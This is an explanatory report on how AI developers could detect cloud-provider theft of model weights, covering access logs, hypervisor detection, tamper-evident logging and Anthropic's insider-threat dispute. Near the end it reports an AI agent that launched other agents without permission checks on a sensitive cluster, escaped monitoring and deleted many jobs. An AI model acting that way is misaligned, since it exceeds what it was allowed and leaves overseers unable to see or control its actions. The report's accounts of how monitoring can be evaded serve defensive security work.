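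This is a reason to have read logs as well as staff-access logs. If a developer could have only one for its checkpoint storage, the read log might be the better choice, because it can show access under a forged customer identity and perhaps also access by an employee who uses the normal storage service. It would not record someone copying files directly from the storage backend.

The cases also poorly represent what could happen to a training run. They mostly involve email, login systems and a website, where intruders sent requests to services that could log those requests. None is known to involve someone reading a server's memory through the hypervisor or taking control of a BMC. Each case became public only because somebody noticed it, so the cases can't show how often customers or providers miss an intrusion.

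### Why no GPU cluster appears in the table

We found no public report of a provider-side compromise on a rented GPU cluster at CoreWeave, Oracle, Nebius, Lambda, Together AI or any other provider. The closest examples are weaknesses that SemiAnalysis' testers exploited to see other tenants' data. The testers reported these weaknesses to the providers.

The lack of reports offers little reassurance, because victims can't be counted on to notice an intrusion and disclose it. Of the 22 organizations that Storm-0558 broke into, only the State Department is known to have detected the intrusion on its own, using a log that most of the others didn't have. GPU tenants normally get no records from the hypervisor, the BMC or the storage backend, so if an intruder had copied a developer's model weights through one of those layers, the developer would probably still not know.

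A provider might know about a compromise and not tell its customers. Its breach-notice clause may not cover model weights, and the Board found that cloud companies don't always disclose flaws in their own infrastructure when the fix requires nothing from customers. Outside researchers also have less reason to look for flaws at neoclouds. SemiAnalysis knows of only one, Together AI, that pays people who report them.

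Whether a theft becomes public also depends on what the thief wants. Oracle's customers found out because someone was trying to sell their data and had to advertise it. If a thief had released a frontier model's weights or put them up for sale, people would probably have heard about it, so the lack of reports is some evidence that this hasn't happened. But a government or rival company that wanted the weights for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

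## Which provider-side compromises a developer could notice

Suppose a developer rents 1,024 servers with eight GPUs each for a training run. The job saves a 2-terabyte checkpoint to the provider's storage every hour. The developer sends its own logs to its SIEM within seconds, keeps a list of planned restarts, and manages the encryption key for its checkpoints. This hypothetical example can show which traces five kinds of compromise would leave and who would have them.

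During a training run, the same programs run on the same servers for weeks and write files of about the same size on schedule, so an extra login or an extra read of a checkpoint stands out to the developer. Restarts are less informative, because a hardware fault could explain almost any of them.

### A support engineer misuses an approved session

If a network card fails in one server, an engineer from the provider could cite the fault to get the developer's approval for access, and then also open a checkpoint during the repair.

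The provider's access tool should record the request and the approval, and perhaps the commands. The developer may also have records. Its server logs the login, its security software can log each program the engineer starts, and the storage service can log the reading of a checkpoint if the developer has turned that on. The engineer didn't need to open a checkpoint to fix a network card, so the read should raise questions.

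On CoreWeave, the developer learns of the login immediately but has to ask for the list of commands, unless its own software on the server recorded them. Google's staff-access log would show the file and the support case, but not how much the engineer copied. On Amazon's virtual machines, the engineer can't log in to the host, and CloudTrail shows any use of the support role to read metadata. AWS also requires more than one person to approve sensitive operations on its internal systems. This should make it harder for one employee to act alone, but AWS doesn't mention showing customers the approvals.

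The developer knows about this visit in advance, so it can limit the damage. Before approving the request, it can take the faulty server out of the job and remove that server's access to the checkpoints.

### Someone enters without using the approval tool

An intruder could steal a maintenance key like the one SemiAnalysis found, which opened every server in a cluster. The intruder would not submit a request, so the approval log would have no record of the intrusion.

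The developer can still notice an intruder who logs in to a server's operating system. An automatic check can compare every login from a provider account with the approved requests and raise an alarm when none covers that server at that time. On CoreWeave, the developer can do the same with commands to the Kubernetes interface, because CoreWeave can forward the log of those commands in real time.

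If the intruder stays beneath the operating system, for example in a management gateway, the main evidence is in the provider's gateway and network logs. AWS monitors both, as well as its hosts. Google's staff-access log might contain an entry if the intruder used a tool that the log covers, but a customer can't count on that.

### An intruder controls the hypervisor or the host

A hypervisor can observe everything in an ordinary virtual machine. According to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026), security researchers use this ability to look for intruders from outside the machine, partly because software inside it has difficulty detecting the observer. An intruder who controls the hypervisor is similarly hard to detect from inside the machine.

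The provider may have records of commands to the hypervisor, changes to its software, and crashes. From inside the virtual machine, the developer might see only a short pause or an unexplained restart. Researchers have tried to find better signs of a compromise.

Tuzel, Bridgman and Zepf (2018) modified Xen, an open-source hypervisor, to spy on a virtual machine, then tested whether sensors inside the machine could detect this. Some sensors measured how long individual instructions and memory accesses took. When a hypervisor intercepts one, the processor pauses the virtual machine, saves its state and hands control to the hypervisor, which causes a measurable delay.

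Another sensor checked for a hypervisor reading memory without pausing the machine. It cleared a small piece of memory from the processor's cache, waited, and timed how long the processor took to load it again. An unusually fast load suggested that something else had read the same memory in the meantime.

The sensors could reliably detect access that differed from the hypervisor's normal behavior. The timing test was also fairly demanding, because the modified hypervisor returned control immediately after each interception. A hypervisor that did more work before returning control would cause a longer delay.

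But the sensors need baseline measurements of what is normal on that machine. In the slides for *Who Watches the Watcher?* (2018), Tuzel calls the work a first look and leaves continuous monitoring for later. He also warns that newer processor features reduce the delays some sensors rely on.

These sensors would be harder to use in a training cluster. The study tested ordinary processors and their memory, but during training most of the weights are in GPU memory. False alarms would also add up quickly across many servers. If each server's sensors raised one false alarm per 1,000 hours (a hypothetical rate), 1,024 servers would produce about one every hour.

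Detecting only that a hypervisor exists is easier but less useful. *Pouring Cloud Virtualization Security Inside Out* (2014) explains that virtual machines are everywhere in the cloud, so finding one doesn't suggest an attack. Finding a hypervisor on a bare-metal server would be alarming, because the developer rented a machine without one.

A hypervisor that behaved exactly like the hardware and took no extra time would be undetectable by any program running on it, but *On the Impossibility of a Perfect Hypervisor* (2025) argues that no such hypervisor can exist. Real hypervisors should therefore leave some trace, though a developer might not be able to distinguish it from the ordinary noise of a busy server.

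A developer could also watch for changes in the host's software. Providers usually keep the version of the host's operating system kernel secret, but *Hyperprobe*, a research tool, tries to work it out from inside a virtual machine. An unexpected version change would give the developer a reason to ask the provider about it, although a routine update would look the same.

Confidential virtual machines give a clearer signal of some kinds of tampering. On AMD's version, the hardware raises a fault if the hypervisor swaps pages of memory, replays old data or remaps addresses, according to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026). The virtual machine can catch these faults, and the developer should send them to its SIEM. A hypervisor that only reads the encrypted memory doesn't trigger a fault.

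The same isolation makes it harder for the developer to monitor its own machine from outside. *RealmEye* (2026) warns that malware inside a confidential virtual machine could steal model weights while the isolation hides it. The paper's monitor runs beneath the operating system, in the small trusted program that manages Arm's confidential virtual machines. On a simulated Arm system, it caught a real rootkit, a type of malware that hides itself, concealing programs and altering the operating system. The developer would need the provider or chipmaker to install such a monitor.

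### Someone copies a checkpoint inside the storage backend

A provider employee can copy a checkpoint within the storage backend without touching the training servers. The training job continues, the original file doesn't change, and the developer sees no login. The provider may have a record of the employee's administrator session and of the traffic between its storage servers.

The developer's best clue is its key log. If a provider employee decrypts a checkpoint, the log should show a use of the key that the developer can't explain. If the employee only copies the encrypted file, the developer might notice that saving a checkpoint took longer than usual because the storage was busy, but replacing a failed disk could cause the same delay.

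Of the four set-ups compared below, only Google's would add an entry to the staff-access log if an employee opened the checkpoint with a covered tool.

Someone could also remove a disk. AWS doesn't let storage media leave its data centers until it has wiped or destroyed them, so an unexplained missing disk should prompt an investigation at AWS. The developer would probably find out only if AWS decided to tell them.

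### Someone alters the BMC or DPU software

If an intruder changes a BMC's firmware over the management network, the provider may have a record of the login and the update. If someone made the change before the developer received the server, the provider may have no record of it from the rental period.

The developer could notice a restart it hadn't planned, followed by a different firmware fingerprint in the next attestation report. This would be strong evidence of a compromise if the report covers the altered device and the provider hadn't announced an update.

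A large cluster makes the comparison easier. If 1,023 servers report the same BMC fingerprint and one reports a different one, the developer can spot the odd server without knowing the correct value. This doesn't help if the intruder altered every server in the same way, so the developer also needs a list of approved versions.

Microsoft is trying to make such lists easier to trust. On November 17, its *Artifact Signing with Signing Transparency* (2026) announced a private preview of a signing transparency service. Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD are exploring how the service could let outsiders independently verify where hardware comes from. A similar record for BMC and DPU firmware would help developers check what the provider had installed.

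### The four set-ups compared

In the table, "visible" means that the developer would have a record without asking the provider. "Only through the provider" means that the provider should have a record, but the developer can see it only if the provider shares it. "Not visible" means that we found no public document describing a record that would show the event.

For the bare-metal column, the developer runs its own operating system, has deleted the provider's accounts, and encrypts checkpoints before uploading them.

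| Event | Amazon virtual machines | Google with staff-access logs | CoreWeave with Support Access Management | Bare metal with attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused support session | Visible for the support role; otherwise only through the provider | Visible | Visible; full command list only on request | Visible in the developer's own logs |
| Entry outside the approval tool | Only through the provider | Only through the provider | Visible if the intruder logs in to a server or uses Kubernetes | Visible if the intruder logs in to the operating system |
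| Control of the hypervisor or host | Only through the provider | Only through the provider | Visible at first, if the developer's software on the server catches the break-in | Visible if the developer's logs catch the break-in or a later report shows changed software |
| Copy inside the storage backend | Only through the provider | Visible if an employee uses a covered tool | Not visible | Not visible, but the copy is encrypted |
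| Altered BMC or DPU software | Only through the provider | Only through the provider | Only through the provider | Visible at the next check if the report covers the device; otherwise only through the provider |

CoreWeave and bare metal look better than Amazon in the second and third rows because the developer can run its own monitoring directly on the server and would see more. They aren't necessarily safer overall, because Nitro's limits on staff should make some of these compromises much harder to carry out on Amazon's machines.

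Storage may be the deciding factor for a developer choosing among the four providers. Google offers the most visibility into storage, and developers on the other three can encrypt checkpoints before uploading them.

### Why a log entry may not be enough

A log can reveal a compromise only if it covers the path the intruder takes, it remains accurate after the compromise, and someone reviews it in time to act.

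Suppose the logs cover 60% of the paths an intruder might take. When they do, there is a 50% chance that the log stays accurate, and when it does, a 50% chance that someone reviews it in time. These numbers are invented, but together they give a 15% chance of detection:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15

A developer that reviewed every entry in time would double this to 30%, but going higher would require better logs. If nobody logs the storage backend, the chance of noticing a compromise there from the logs is zero, however good the analysts are.

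A second log can also help if it fails independently of the first. If a key log had the same 15% chance of revealing the compromise, the chance that at least one of the two would reveal it would be about 28%. Two logs on the same host wouldn't offer this benefit, because an intruder who controlled the host could interfere with both.

*A Blockchain-based Flight Data Recorder for Cloud Accountability* (2018) describes similar requirements for cloud logs, although they concern broken service agreements. The log should eventually report every violation, report no false ones, and let a third party check each report. A delayed report may be good enough for a billing dispute, but a developer trying to stop a theft needs it within minutes.

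### How to make a provider's log harder to falsify

A hash chain is a common way to detect tampering with a log. Each entry includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, so if someone later deletes or changes an entry, the fingerprints after it no longer match.

Fingerprinting log entries protects only those written before the compromise. Someone who has taken over the logging system can then write false entries with matching fingerprints. AWS uses fingerprints to protect CloudTrail logs, but *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, points out that this still requires customers to trust AWS. That is a problem if AWS is the other party in a dispute.

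*SecLaaS* (Zawoad, Dutta and Hasan, 2013) proposes a way to detect whether a provider has changed its earlier records. The system collects logs from the host, links them in a hash chain, and encrypts some of the sensitive details. At the end of each day, the provider signs a compact proof of that day's entries and publishes it online. The provider can also share the proof with other cloud companies, so that a valid copy survives as long as one of them is honest.

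If the provider later removes the second of three entries, an auditor can tell that something is missing because the third entry's fingerprint depends on the second. If the provider changes the third entry to hide the gap, the new version won't match the published proof.

Zawoad and colleagues built a prototype on the open-source cloud software OpenStack and tested it with network logs from two virtual machines. They assume that the provider is honest when it publishes each proof. An intruder who altered the log before publication could get false entries into a valid proof, so daily publication leaves up to 24 hours for tampering. For a training cluster, the provider would need to publish proofs much more often or send each entry to the developer immediately.

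Transparency logs, such as the one Apple uses for its server software, similarly let readers detect changes to recorded history. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) stresses that the surrounding system must still ensure that every relevant event is recorded. For example, even a complete and accurate public log of approved support visits would not show an unapproved visit.

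Another approach is to check what the machine did by replaying its work, instead of trusting the provider's account. *Accountable Virtual Machines*, a 2010 paper by Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, describes a design in which the provider's machine records everything needed to repeat its work, including incoming messages and unpredictable events such as the exact timing of interrupts. The machine also signs each outgoing message together with a fingerprint of its log, and the customer keeps these signatures.

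Later, the customer runs a trusted copy of the software with the recorded inputs. If the copy sends different messages, or the log doesn't match the signatures, the customer has evidence it can show a third party. The customer doesn't have to trust the provider's hypervisor, even though the hypervisor keeps the log.

Haeberlen and colleagues tested this on the online game Counter-Strike and caught all 26 cheats they had downloaded. The game's frame rate fell by 13%, and each player's log grew by about 148 megabytes an hour after compression. At that rate, 1,024 servers would produce about 150 gigabytes an hour, but training servers exchange far more data than a player's computer does.

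Replay takes roughly as long as the original work, so checking a whole training run would require a second cluster. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest spot-checking long jobs, starting from saved snapshots. A developer could try something similar with its checkpoints. Repeating one hour of training a day would add about 4% to the computing bill, but a change during an unchecked hour could affect the model without appearing in later checks.

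The prototype worked with only one processor core. *AUDITA* (2026), which extends these ideas to AI agents, notes that the method needs a reference copy that always behaves the same way. Training on GPUs often gives slightly different results each time, so the developer would first have to make it repeatable or decide how much difference to accept.

Replay is also better at detecting sabotage than theft, because the replay can match perfectly if an intruder copies the weights from memory without changing the job. Haeberlen and colleagues say that detecting some leaks would require trusted components on the provider's machine.

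A developer can make its logs more reliable without the provider's help by sending copies to several places. *Strategies for Intrusion Monitoring in Cloud Services* (2024) describes a system in which several servers hold copies with codes that reveal changes. The records survive even if an intruder restarts a virtual machine to erase its history. The paper acknowledges that an intruder might reach all the servers and suggests sending another copy to the host beneath them. A developer worried about its provider would do better to send that copy to a system outside the provider's cloud.

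Logging software also has to keep up with busy servers. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing tamper-evident systems lose a lot of data under heavy load. The paper's alternative, Nitro (unrelated to AWS's Nitro), performed 10 to 25 times better under high stress and lost almost no data.

*PS-UIE* (2026) logs which programs run in a confidential virtual machine and keeps the log in a protected layer that the operating system can't change. Linux only passes the log on to whoever checks it, so an intruder who takes over Linux can't rewrite earlier entries unnoticed. This helps protect the developer's own evidence, but the log doesn't record what happens in the provider's storage or management hardware.

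Microsoft is now introducing an outside observer for some European customers. Under its original plan for Data Guardian, Microsoft's own staff in Europe would control engineers' remote access. On October 20, Microsoft announced that a European partner would oversee remote logins to customers' production systems, according to *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). A tool called Production Touch Ledger will keep records that nobody can change without detection.

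Microsoft has said that Data Guardian applies to all remote access by its engineers to systems that store and process customer data in Europe (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, *One year on*, 2026). If the partner watches sessions as they happen, the records could be more accurate and review could be faster. But the service is for customers in the EU and the European Free Trade Association, and oversight of remote logins wouldn't cover a technician working inside a data center. A developer would also want its own copy of the ledger.

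### How fast a checkpoint can leave

Copying a 2-terabyte checkpoint at 10 gigabits per second takes about 27 minutes, but CoreWeave may take 24 hours to provide a session log.

The next table shows how much data could cross the same link before a record arrived. It includes Oracle for comparison, although Oracle's command log doesn't cover rented GPU clusters.

| Record | Delay | What could cross a 10-gigabit link in that time |
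|---|---|---|
| Google's sample staff-access entry | About 13 seconds | 16 gigabytes, less than 1% of a checkpoint |
| Oracle's command log | Typically up to 30 seconds | 38 gigabytes, about 2% of a checkpoint |
| CoreWeave's session log | Up to 24 hours after the request | All 24 checkpoints saved that day, with time to spare |
| Azure's emailed access report | Up to about five weeks | Every checkpoint saved since the last report |

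Microsoft's *Transparency logs (preview)* describes the Azure report as a preview feature for government and regulated customers. On the first Wednesday of each month, Microsoft emails these customers a list of the times its engineers received temporary access to their resources. The list gives the service, the engineer's role and office location, and the maximum duration of the access, but it omits access to data center hardware. The report could help a customer prepare for an audit, but it would arrive too late to stop someone from copying data.

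A fast log is useful only if the response is also fast. If an alert arrives after 30 seconds but an analyst takes half an hour to open it, the copy will already be complete. For access to checkpoints, the developer could have software suspend the session automatically and let a person decide whether to restore it. A false alarm would interrupt a repair, but that is usually much less harmful than losing the weights.

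A late record is still useful, because a developer who read a session log the next day could cancel stolen credentials, check other servers and find out which checkpoints the engineer opened.

The developer can also slow down the copy by limiting outgoing traffic, since training needs fast connections inside the cluster but usually not to the internet. At 100 megabits per second, the same checkpoint takes about 44 hours to copy out, so even a log that arrives after 24 hours could help stop the transfer. The developer can set this limit on connections it controls, but the provider would have to set it on the storage backend and the management network.

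## Whether AI developers treat their cloud provider as a threat

Encrypting checkpoints, checking attestation reports and keeping someone on call to answer access requests all cost money and slow engineers down. Whether they are worthwhile depends on who the developer thinks might steal from it. A developer worried mainly about criminals on the internet gets help from its cloud company's large security team, but one worried about the cloud company's own staff or executives needs evidence those people can't alter.

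Anthropic has published a fairly detailed list of the attackers it defends against. In November 2025, this led to a public argument about whether the list included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which host its Claude models.

### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force during the dispute. Under it, Anthropic applied stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass harm.

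Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reproduces the security standard, whose goal was to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights." Those attackers included criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams and internal employees. Anthropic excluded governments that target it specifically and about ten other groups with comparable resources and the ability to develop new kinds of attack.

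A footnote divided insiders into two groups. Anthropic would defend against "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process model weights. It wouldn't promise to stop "sophisticated" insiders, who have lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access.

This exclusion was new. Until May 14, 2025, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to its policy page. Anthropic (2026) calls the change a minor revision. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than from theft. It therefore thought the few employees able to steal a model didn't add much to that risk.

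Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections about a week later, and the timing drew criticism. One critic also pointed out that criminals often break in by taking over an insider's account, so a company that can't stop its insiders may not be able to stop organized crime either. The same reasoning applies to the accounts of a cloud company's engineers.

In its ASL-3 plans, Anthropic treated cloud infrastructure providers mostly as companies that someone else might attack. It listed such attacks among its supply-chain risks, and it required partners that host its models to have audit logging, access approval and protections against insider threats. But it didn't write that partners must give it copies of their logs.

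### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that runs an online forum on AI risk, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. He had shared a version of the argument with Anthropic a month or two earlier.

Habryka reasoned that a promise to resist corporate espionage teams must cover any such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Claude was available in many of their cloud regions, so its weights were probably in many of their ordinary data centers. If a senior executive approved a theft, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the servers. He believed a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty.

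He also doubted that Anthropic could check who had touched the servers. He thought Anthropic probably lacked access to the cameras and to entry logs that the provider couldn't alter. Even with both, it would struggle to confirm that the cameras covered the right machines or that the servers were where the provider said they were.

Habryka cited the paper on confidential inference by Pattern Labs and Anthropic as further evidence. The paper describes protections that most data centers don't yet have, and he took this as a sign that Anthropic's own providers didn't fully meet the paper's recommendations. This inference is reasonable but not proof, since Anthropic could have had private arrangements with its providers.

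Habryka's complaint was that a published commitment should mean what it appears to mean. He didn't call Anthropic reckless, and he considered its security commitments unrealistically ambitious. He also wasn't sure that better security at Anthropic would be good for the world. If rivals can steal a model, companies have less reason to race to build one, and outsiders may be able to examine what a secretive developer has made.

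### Anthropic's replies and the meaning of "insider"

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the ASL-3 protections cover every cloud environment and that Anthropic had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether Anthropic was confident that its providers couldn't extract the weights even with their executives' support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the May change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

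Those two answers are compatible, but together they are less reassuring than the first seems on its own. Anthropic can apply the same standard in every cloud while that standard does not cover the people Habryka was worried about.

Holden Karnofsky, who also replied for Anthropic, said directly that this threat was out of scope. He counted people at partner companies with authorized access as insiders, citing CISA's definition of insider threats. Habryka and the people he had consulted had assumed that "insiders" meant Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that Karnofsky's definition would put 2,000 to 3,000 people out of scope, rather than 50 to 100.

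Karnofsky disagreed with that estimate. He had been thinking of people authorized to access the weights themselves, and he didn't believe thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had that permission. But the footnote referred to access to "systems that process model weights", which is much broader. Karnofsky said he had asked around and still wasn't sure why Anthropic had worded it that way.

A data center manager may be able to reach a server without having permission to access the model weights on it.

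| Meaning of "sophisticated insider" | Is the data center manager excluded? | Consequence for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with access to machines that process weights | Yes | The promise leaves out many people at other companies, some of them rivals |
| Only people authorized to access the weights | No | Anthropic has to be highly protected against a team that includes the manager |

Habryka therefore argued that Anthropic was in violation even under Karnofsky's narrower meaning. Karnofsky guessed that people without authorized access would find it quite difficult to extract the weights, though he wasn't confident. Habryka gave a 75% chance that a neutral judge would prefer his reading. Karnofsky remained unconvinced but said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

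Habryka has the stronger argument about the text, because few readers would guess that "internal employees" could include a technician at Microsoft. Karnofsky's account of what Anthropic was trying to prevent is also plausible. He was mainly concerned about terrorists and other small groups, and a theft by Amazon's leadership wouldn't obviously give those groups access to Claude.

### How likely is such a theft?

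Habryka estimated a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a corporate espionage team capable of the theft. He gave about a 6% chance that any of them would decide within the next year that an attempt was worth the risk. Both figures were rough personal guesses.

If the three companies were equally likely to try and decided independently, an overall chance of 6% would mean about 2% for each. Each additional provider with a copy of the weights would raise the overall chance, and the developer's security against this threat would be only as good as its weakest provider's.

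Karnofsky doubted that these companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners. He also thought their executives were unlikely to approve such a theft, at least until AI is far more capable. Another participant thought there was almost no chance that Microsoft spies on its American customers, because a theft would probably be a felony that could send executives to prison and permanently damage the company. Habryka replied that companies under pressure sometimes commit crimes, citing Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

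He also described a situation in which theft might look profitable. Suppose 30% of a company's market value depends on having the best AI model, and stealing a rival's weights makes this 10 percentage points more likely. The expected gain is 3% of the company's value:

0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03

If the chance of getting caught is 10%, the theft pays on average as long as exposure would cost the company less than 30% of its value. If the chance is 50%, that threshold falls to 6%. The calculation ignores prison sentences and assumes that executives care only about the share price, so it surely overstates the appeal of theft.

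But it shows why visibility matters even against a powerful provider. The developer needs only enough independent evidence to make the provider's executives doubt they would get away with a theft, even if its logs wouldn't catch every one. Executives would also have to involve technicians, engineers and someone to use the stolen model, and any of them might talk.

One commenter defended the providers by citing AWS's Nitro System and arguing that standing next to a server doesn't mean someone can read its memory. This is a good answer to the concern that an executive could walk up to a machine, but it is weaker against a skilled team with time and equipment, given how cheaply researchers broke other hardware protections in 2025.

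### RAND's five security levels

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "corporate espionage" for attackers with very different abilities. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, offers a more precise scale. Each security level (SL) describes a system that can probably stop attackers up to a certain strength.

| Level | Strongest attacker the system should stop |
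|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organizations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND's main recommendations include keeping model weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and using confidential computing. These measures apply to cloud staff as well as the developer's own employees. They rely more on restricting access than on the provider's logs.

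The scale ranks attackers mainly by skill and resources, so it fits cloud companies imperfectly. A provider's technician can use a badge to open a server that an outside team might need months and a previously unknown software flaw to reach. A developer that claims SL3 should therefore explain whether "insiders" includes the provider's technicians.

The SL5 Task Force works on how AI companies could reach the highest security level. Its approach relies on isolating the model weights in a specially protected facility with very few outside connections. A log from the operator would be useful but couldn't be the main defense, because an attacker may have recruited the facility's own staff. Isolation has to start early because it is hard to add to a data center that is already running.

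### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, contains no specific requirements for compute or cloud providers. In it, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections and refers readers to its regular Risk Reports for details. Anthropic had completely rewritten the policy on February 24, 2026, separating what it plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry.

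Those reports still do not resolve the dispute over insiders. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic again included corporate espionage among the threats it defends against and excluded sophisticated insiders, whom it still defined as those with access to "systems that process model weights". Karnofsky had been unable to explain that wording. The report also lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms among the places where customers can use Claude.

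Anthropic also lists ten notable security controls there. They include limits on how fast data can leave sensitive environments, a requirement that a second employee approve access to model weights, and a rule that rejects privileged commands from unapproved network locations. Most would help against an intruder who has stolen a login. None records what the provider's staff did, and limits on network transfers wouldn't stop someone from physically removing the data.

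Anthropic kept its exclusions in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security practitioner, cites Anthropic's statement that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can currently stop sophisticated insiders or states with new attack methods. Anthropic expects the problem to get harder as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies. It also expects weight theft to become more attractive as it closes off easier ways of copying a model's abilities.

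In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticized Anthropic for still excluding governments when its unreleased model was even more capable than the ones it sold. For AI that could automate most AI research, Anthropic itself recommends that developers reach roughly RAND's SL4 and prevent even insiders with the highest access from causing catastrophic harm. But it makes these recommendations for the industry and doesn't commit to following them alone.

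Under the recommendation most relevant to Habryka's argument, developers that follow a credible industry-wide safety regime wouldn't need to treat one another as threats to their weights. If Google were part of such a regime, Anthropic could reasonably spend less on protecting Claude from Google's executives. Without one, the recommendation gives Anthropic no reason to exclude those executives from the threats it protects against.

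Anthropic is also building its own data centers and using more bare metal, so on October 19 it added security goals for physical data centers and for the platforms underneath its software. It aims to make most of the security improvements on its wider list by July 2027. In its own data centers, Anthropic could keep the door records, camera footage and BMC logs that a cloud company would normally hold, but it would then have to watch its own technicians just as closely.

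Complete isolation looks harder. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon. The prototypes didn't focus on comparably strong physical security.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI was more direct about infrastructure providers in its May 2024 post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*. It wanted tenant isolation strong enough that a provider's weaknesses couldn't expose a developer's models. It also proposed keeping weights encrypted until they reach an approved GPU and tightening data center rules, such as by requiring constant monitoring and two people for sensitive work.

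OpenAI asked for audits of AI infrastructure against security standards, so that developers could be sure providers were protecting their intellectual property. It didn't ask for a live record of staff access. OpenAI's post was a proposal for the industry, and the company didn't claim that its own providers already met it.

Google DeepMind has less reason to discuss outside providers because Google owns the data centers it mainly uses. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework matches dangerous capabilities with security levels roughly in line with RAND's, recommending SL2 for several kinds of misuse and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Google employees run the servers, so the risk from provider staff is an ordinary insider risk. DeepMind's engineers may still be unable to see what Google's data center staff do, but Google can investigate both groups.

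| Statement | Does it cover provider staff? | Does it ask for provider logs? | Does it ask for isolation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | Disputed | Partners must keep audit logs; no requirement to share them | Partly, through separated networks and traffic limits |
| OpenAI, 2024 post | Yes | No, audits instead | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | Not separately | No | Only through the RAND levels |
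| RAND, 2024 report | Yes, as insiders | Not among its main recommendations | Yes, increasingly at higher levels |
| SL5 Task Force | Yes | Not as the main defense | Yes, as the main defense |

None of these documents includes a request for a timely log of access by the provider's staff, which Google, Oracle and CoreWeave already offer in some form. Developers may ask for such logs in private contracts. But if they wanted them to become standard, a public request would probably get the attention of GPU neoclouds that don't offer them.

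### One employee, a rival's leadership or a state

The provider and the developer both want to stop **a single dishonest employee**. The provider loses customers if one of its engineers steals a model, so it has good reason to keep accurate logs and read them. The engineer usually can't alter every system that records staff access. A copy of the staff-access log is most useful against this adversary. A dishonest employee is also the most likely of the three threats, so a developer should deal with it first.

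If the provider's leadership orders the theft, the developer cannot rely on the provider's access log, because the provider could leave out its own visits. An approval system would have the same weakness, since the developer could refuse only the visits that the provider chose to report. The developer would have to rely on evidence from elsewhere, such as requests to a key service outside the provider's cloud or attestation that another company checks. Even these have limits when the provider controls the building. Most of the protection would come from the law and the difficulty of keeping such a project secret.

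A state can recruit one of the provider's employees or break into its systems, in which case the provider is also a victim and might find the intrusion in its own records. A state can also legally compel the provider to hand over data, and the provider may not be allowed to tell the customer. States can afford the equipment and specialists to attack the hardware itself. Only isolation and very strict physical security offer much protection, and Anthropic says that nobody in the industry has reached that standard.

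This suggests spending in stages, starting with staff-access logs, separate keys for checkpoints and a check on unexplained logins. These cost little compared with a training run and cover the most likely case. Protecting weights from a provider's executives costs far more and makes sense mainly when the provider is also a rival or the model is unusually dangerous. For a developer that fears a determined state, buying better logs from the same provider would be a poor use of money.

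Developers also have gaps in how they monitor their own systems. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an AI agent working for an Anthropic employee started other agents without the usual permission checks, on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's monitoring didn't cover these agents, and Anthropic learned about them only because one deleted many jobs. Karnofsky's position is stronger when a developer still has gaps like this, since an additional security engineer might do more good watching the developer's own systems than the provider's.

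Anthropic had expected to need 5–10% of its employees in security or closely related roles, and in May 2025 the share was 5.2%. Anthropic didn't publish how much of these employees' time went to monitoring cloud providers.

### What a public claim can rest on

A developer that claims to be secure against an attacker can have outside experts test its own controls, for example by checking whether two people really have to approve access to the weights or whether a large transfer sets off an alarm. For the layers the provider runs, the developer usually has the provider's description, an audit report and whatever records the contract entitles it to. A developer that has never seen a provider's BMC logs can't honestly cite a lack of known break-ins as evidence that the BMCs are secure.

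Confidentiality makes the claim harder to check. Clinton couldn't discuss Anthropic's partnerships, and there are good reasons not to publish the details of a defense. Anthropic lists contractual obligations to third parties among its reasons for removing information from public Risk Reports. So when Anthropic doesn't describe a provider's work, readers can't tell whether the provider is doing excellent work or very little.

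Outside reviewers can narrow this gap. Under its current policy, Anthropic must get an external review when a Risk Report covers highly capable models and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. The reviewers see nearly everything and publish their opinion, including any disagreement. But they review Anthropic's report, and Anthropic doesn't commit to getting them the provider's logs. A reviewer able to compare a month of the provider's door records with its repair tickets could say much more.

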